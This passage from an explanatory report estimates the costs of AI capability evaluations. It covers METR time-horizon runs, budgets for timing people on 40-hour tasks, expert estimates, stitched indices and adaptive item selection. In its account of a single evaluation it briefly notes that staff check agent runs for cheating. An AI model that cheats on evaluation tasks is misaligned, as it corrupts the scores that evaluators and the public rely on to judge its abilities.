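A suite based on outside contractors' times can't simply add staff times from a company's own work records, even if those cost nothing to collect. Kwa and colleagues compared the two kinds of timing on a few real issues from one of METR's code repositories. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, and the agents' results fitted the contractors' times much better.

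### One evaluation from start to finish

Once the tasks are ready, each new model has to be evaluated, which METR says typically takes at least one to two weeks. Staff first have to get the model working. For an unreleased model, that means setting up access controls and debugging unfamiliar software. For an open-weight model, they need a hosting company that runs it correctly and, because most of the tasks are private, keeps no data.

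With six attempts at each task, an evaluation has about 1,000 runs. These should take about a day, but in practice the infrastructure breaks or a task needs fixing, and staff have to restart some of them. Staff then check for cheating and for runs that used up their tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) before METR calculates a horizon.

Getting good performance out of a model can take even longer. Kwa and colleagues spent two to three engineer-weeks each on o1 and the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet. METR's limited capacity also leaves gaps in the series. After its 8 May 2026 update, METR had still not published horizons for some recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

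The agents themselves are fairly cheap compared with people. In the 2025 study, more than 80% of successful runs cost less than a tenth of what a person would have cost at about $144 an hour. A later analysis of METR's data found that frontier models complete tasks at their 50% horizon for roughly 3% of the human cost, and that this share had not risen as the models improved. An agent rebuilt gotree for $251, which is between 0.4% and 3% of the $8,000 to $68,000 that two to 17 weeks of an engineer's time would cost at $100 an hour.

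Those percentages may understate what a maintainer would pay, because a failing agent can keep using tokens until it reaches its limit. MirrorCode's current limit is ten billion tokens per attempt. At an assumed average price of $1 per million tokens, an attempt that reached that limit would cost $10,000, 40 times as much as the gotree run.

Spending also affects the score. Kwa and colleagues gave agents enough tokens for their success rates to level off. METR (2026) pointed out in July that a score obtained this way isn't well defined if performance never levels off. In that case, a maintainer has to choose a spending limit and publish it with the result, or two groups could report different horizons for the same model because one spent more.

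Checking takes little effort as long as a program can do the scoring. For the repository issues, people graded the work. The code's maintainers took an average of 3.5 minutes per attempt, and contractors took 8. The maintainers were also much more consistent, with correlations between graders of 88 to 91%, compared with 50 to 60% for contractors. At 3.5 minutes each, 1,000 attempts would take 58 hours to grade. But most of these issues were small, and a grader would need much longer to judge a week's work.

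### A budget for twenty 40-hour tasks

Suppose a maintainer wants twenty new tasks that each take a skilled person 40 hours. Three human attempts at each task come to 2,400 hours, or $240,000 at $100 an hour.

METR offered outsiders a bounty for writing tasks, set at $300 for each hour a task would take a professional, though it has since paused the programme indefinitely. At that rate, writing one 40-hour task would cost roughly $12,000 and writing twenty would cost $240,000.

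| Cost | Assumption | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the tasks | $300 per hour of human time | $240,000, once |
| Timing people | Three attempts per task at $100 an hour | $240,000, once |
| Running an agent | Six attempts per task, each at 3% of the $4,000 human cost | $14,400 per model |
| Checking its attempts | 30 minutes per attempt at $100 an hour | $6,000 per model |

On these assumptions, the maintainer spends $480,000 before testing a single model. Testing ten models would then add $204,000. Running older models on the new tasks to keep the series comparable would cost extra.

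The timing figure is probably too low because it assumes that everyone succeeds. Kwa and colleagues found that on many of their longer tasks, fewer than half of attempts succeeded. If half the people fail after working the full 40 hours, three successes per task require 4,800 hours and $480,000, before bonuses. An early 2026 estimate for two attempts at each of fifty 32-hour tasks was over a million dollars, or more than $300 an hour.

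The estimate for writing longer tasks could be too high, since a task that takes ten times as long to complete may not take ten times as long to write. MirrorCode bases its tasks on existing programs and uses those programs' output as the correct answers. This makes very long tasks much cheaper to write, but it helps only if the maintainer wants to measure skill at rebuilding programs.

AI might eventually do some of the writing, but the AI-designed evaluations that Newsroom America described were not yet useful.

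Calendar time is a separate constraint. In its advert, METR lets contractors work when they like and asks for at least 16 hours before the end of January. Someone who works ten hours a week needs a month to finish a 40-hour task, so several people should work on each task at the same time.

### When the horizon grows tenfold a year

At the current pace, a maintainer who wants the same number of timed tasks near the horizon needs tasks that are ten times as long each year:

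| | Human time per task | Timing bill for twenty tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 40 hours | $240,000 |
| In one year | 400 hours | $2.4 million |
| In two years | 4,000 hours | $24 million |

A 4,000-hour attempt is about two years of full-time work, so the last row isn't a realistic plan at any price. Running agents would also cost more. If agents still cost 3% as much as people, six attempts at each of twenty 400-hour tasks would cost $144,000 per model.

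A maintainer with a fixed budget would have to time fewer tasks, because the $240,000 that pays for timing twenty this year would pay for only two next year. With the slope of 0.6 from earlier examples, the maintainer could estimate an agent's horizon to within a factor of about 1.7 either way from twenty tasks that the agent has an even chance of passing, but only to within a factor of about 5 from two such tasks.

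### What estimates save and what they give up

Expert estimates are much cheaper. If three experts each spend four hours studying a task, twenty tasks require 240 hours and cost $24,000, a tenth of the cost of timing. The saving grows with task length, because an expert doesn't need ten times as long to estimate a task that is ten times as long. This is presumably why METR has relied on estimates for most of its longest tasks.

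Random errors in estimated task lengths partly cancel out when averaged over many tasks. METR's March analysis implied that about 80% of estimates are within a factor of four of a task's true length. If the errors are independent, the geometric mean of the estimated lengths of twenty tasks will typically be wrong by a factor of about 1.3, compared with 1.1 if three people have timed each task.

The estimates may be somewhat worse than that. In an online comment, Alexander Barry recalled hearing that, for some tasks with both estimated and measured times, only 60% of the estimates were within a factor of three of the measured average. Even so, the average of twenty tasks would typically be off by a factor of about 1.3.

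An error that the experts share is more serious. If they all think the projects take twice as long as they actually do, the estimated horizon will be twice the true one, an error equal to 3.6 months of progress at the current pace.

Timing some of the tasks can reveal an error shared across the estimates, and $60,000 would pay for 15 attempts at 40-hour tasks. By the same METR figures, having three people attempt each of five tasks would measure the shared error to within a factor of about 1.7. Having one person attempt each of 15 tasks would measure it to within a factor of about 1.4, because this checks more of the estimates, although each task's timing is less accurate. Both plans need extra money for failed attempts.

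That would detect a large bias but could easily miss a smaller one. Estimates are therefore better for tracking a trend over years than for determining exactly how long a task the latest model can do. ErnestScribbler found the same for METR's existing timings.

### The smaller bill for a stitched index

A stitched index costs almost nothing to calculate, and somebody else has usually paid for the questions. GPQA, the source of the science questions Zhu used to set the scale, reportedly cost about $100,000 to create. Adding it to an index costs only as much as collecting its scores or running the benchmark.

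Collecting comparable scores still takes staff time. Someone has to find out which model version, reasoning setting and harness produced each result, and decide whether two results measure the same thing. When published scores don't cover enough models, the maintainer has to run the missing evaluations. Epoch AI says it is most likely already seeking more scores for any model that doesn't yet have an ECI value.

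Suppose a new benchmark has 500 questions and a model uses 10,000 tokens on each. At an assumed $10 per million tokens, one model costs $50 to run, and twelve common models cost $600. A few hours of an engineer's time would cost more than that.

The cost is much higher if the new benchmark consists of the twenty 40-hour tasks. One attempt at each task costs $2,400 per model, or $28,800 for twelve common models. Six attempts per task would cost $172,800. One attempt per task is probably enough for an index, which uses only the average score for the whole benchmark. On twenty independent tasks, a 50% score has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, which is close to the ECI's typical noise from all sources.

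So linking costs far less than writing and timing the tasks, even when agents have to work for a long time. The index has no timing costs, but someone else has to pay for writing the tasks.

If a developer withdraws an old common model, nobody outside the company can run it on a new benchmark at any price. A maintainer can reduce this risk by including open-weight models and keeping copies of them. But the best open-weight models are usually weaker than the best closed ones, so they help least at the top of the scale, where links are weakest.

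The larger risk is that nobody writes the next benchmark. Benchmark writers choose subjects and difficulty levels for their own reasons, and they can stop updating a test or keep it private. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* page takes its results directly from METR's analysis, so any gap in METR's coverage is also a gap in Epoch AI's. An index maintainer who sees a shortage coming could pay for a hard benchmark. That would give up much of the cost advantage of linking, though the maintainer still wouldn't need to time people doing the tasks.

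### Choosing fewer, more informative questions

Running costs fall if a model answers only the questions that say most about its ability. In adaptive testing, a program starts with a rough guess at the model's ability and picks a question that should reduce the uncertainty most. It updates the guess after the answer, then picks another. For a single ability, the information in a question is

information = slope² × p(1 − p)

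where p is the predicted chance of a correct answer. For a given slope, the information is greatest at an even chance, as it is for tasks in a suite.

*Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues, 2026) extended this to several abilities and accounted for cost. The researchers collected answers from 65 models to 109,564 questions from 27 benchmarks. In each trial, they fitted the method to 55 models and tested it on the other ten. After 16 questions, it predicted a new model's scores on 112 unseen sets of tasks with an average error below seven percentage points.

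Some questions cost much more to run than others because they use more tokens. On GPT-4o, a typical question about faulty tables used 60 times as many tokens as one about world religions. Krumdick and colleagues therefore divided each question's expected information by its expected number of tokens. Suppose one question gives 1 unit of information for 6,000 tokens and another gives 0.25 units for 100. The second gives 15 times as much information per token, so the program should choose several like it before choosing the first.

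With this change, the method reached the seven-point error with 22,000 tokens instead of 141,000, about 85% fewer. The main analysis left out reasoning models, partly because of their cost, although they include most frontier models. A preliminary check suggested that the results also apply to them.

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) reports even larger savings. The study, conducted for the UK AI Security Institute, covered 192 models and eight benchmarks that test how safely models behave. For several benchmarks, about ten adaptively chosen questions were enough, which cut the cost of evaluation by 97 to 99%.

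These large percentage cuts often save little money because the bills were small to begin with. At $10 per million tokens, going from 141,000 tokens to 22,000 saves about $1.20 per model. That helps a developer who tests thousands of versions during training, but it hardly matters to an index that adds a few models a month.

### Why this helps less with long tasks

A suite of long tasks costs more, but there are far fewer tasks to choose from. Krumdick and colleagues could pick 16 questions from a pool of over 100,000, whereas METR had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more in TH1.1. If an agent has a 50% chance of passing each of twenty long tasks, all twenty are equally informative under METR's formula. Dropping ten would halve the running cost but increase the error in the time horizon from a factor of about 1.7 to 2.1.

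Skipping short tasks that a strong agent will almost certainly pass saves little, because they are cheap to run. Suppose a suite has the same number of tasks in each doubling of length, and the cost of running an agent on a task is proportional to the time a human takes to do it. The longest doubling then accounts for about half the total cost and the longest three for about seven eighths, so skipping everything shorter would save only about an eighth.

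Adaptive testing also requires difficulty estimates before it can choose between questions. Krumdick and colleagues got theirs from 55 models that had answered every question. At $14,400 per model, running 55 agents on the twenty long tasks would cost $792,000, more than writing and timing the tasks. METR could use the times humans take instead, but these predict difficulty for AI only roughly. Adaptive testing can't reduce the cost of writing and timing the tasks, because it chooses among finished ones.

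A better way to save money is to run fewer repeated attempts. In the TH1.1 data, all of an agent's attempts at a task had the same result about 83% of the time. A maintainer could run each task twice and continue to six attempts only if the first two results differ. That would average at most 2.7 attempts per task and cut the cost of running the twenty tasks from $14,400 per model to $6,400 or less. Some tasks with mixed results would wrongly look like certain passes or failures, but the maintainer would keep every task, which matters more to precision than extra attempts.
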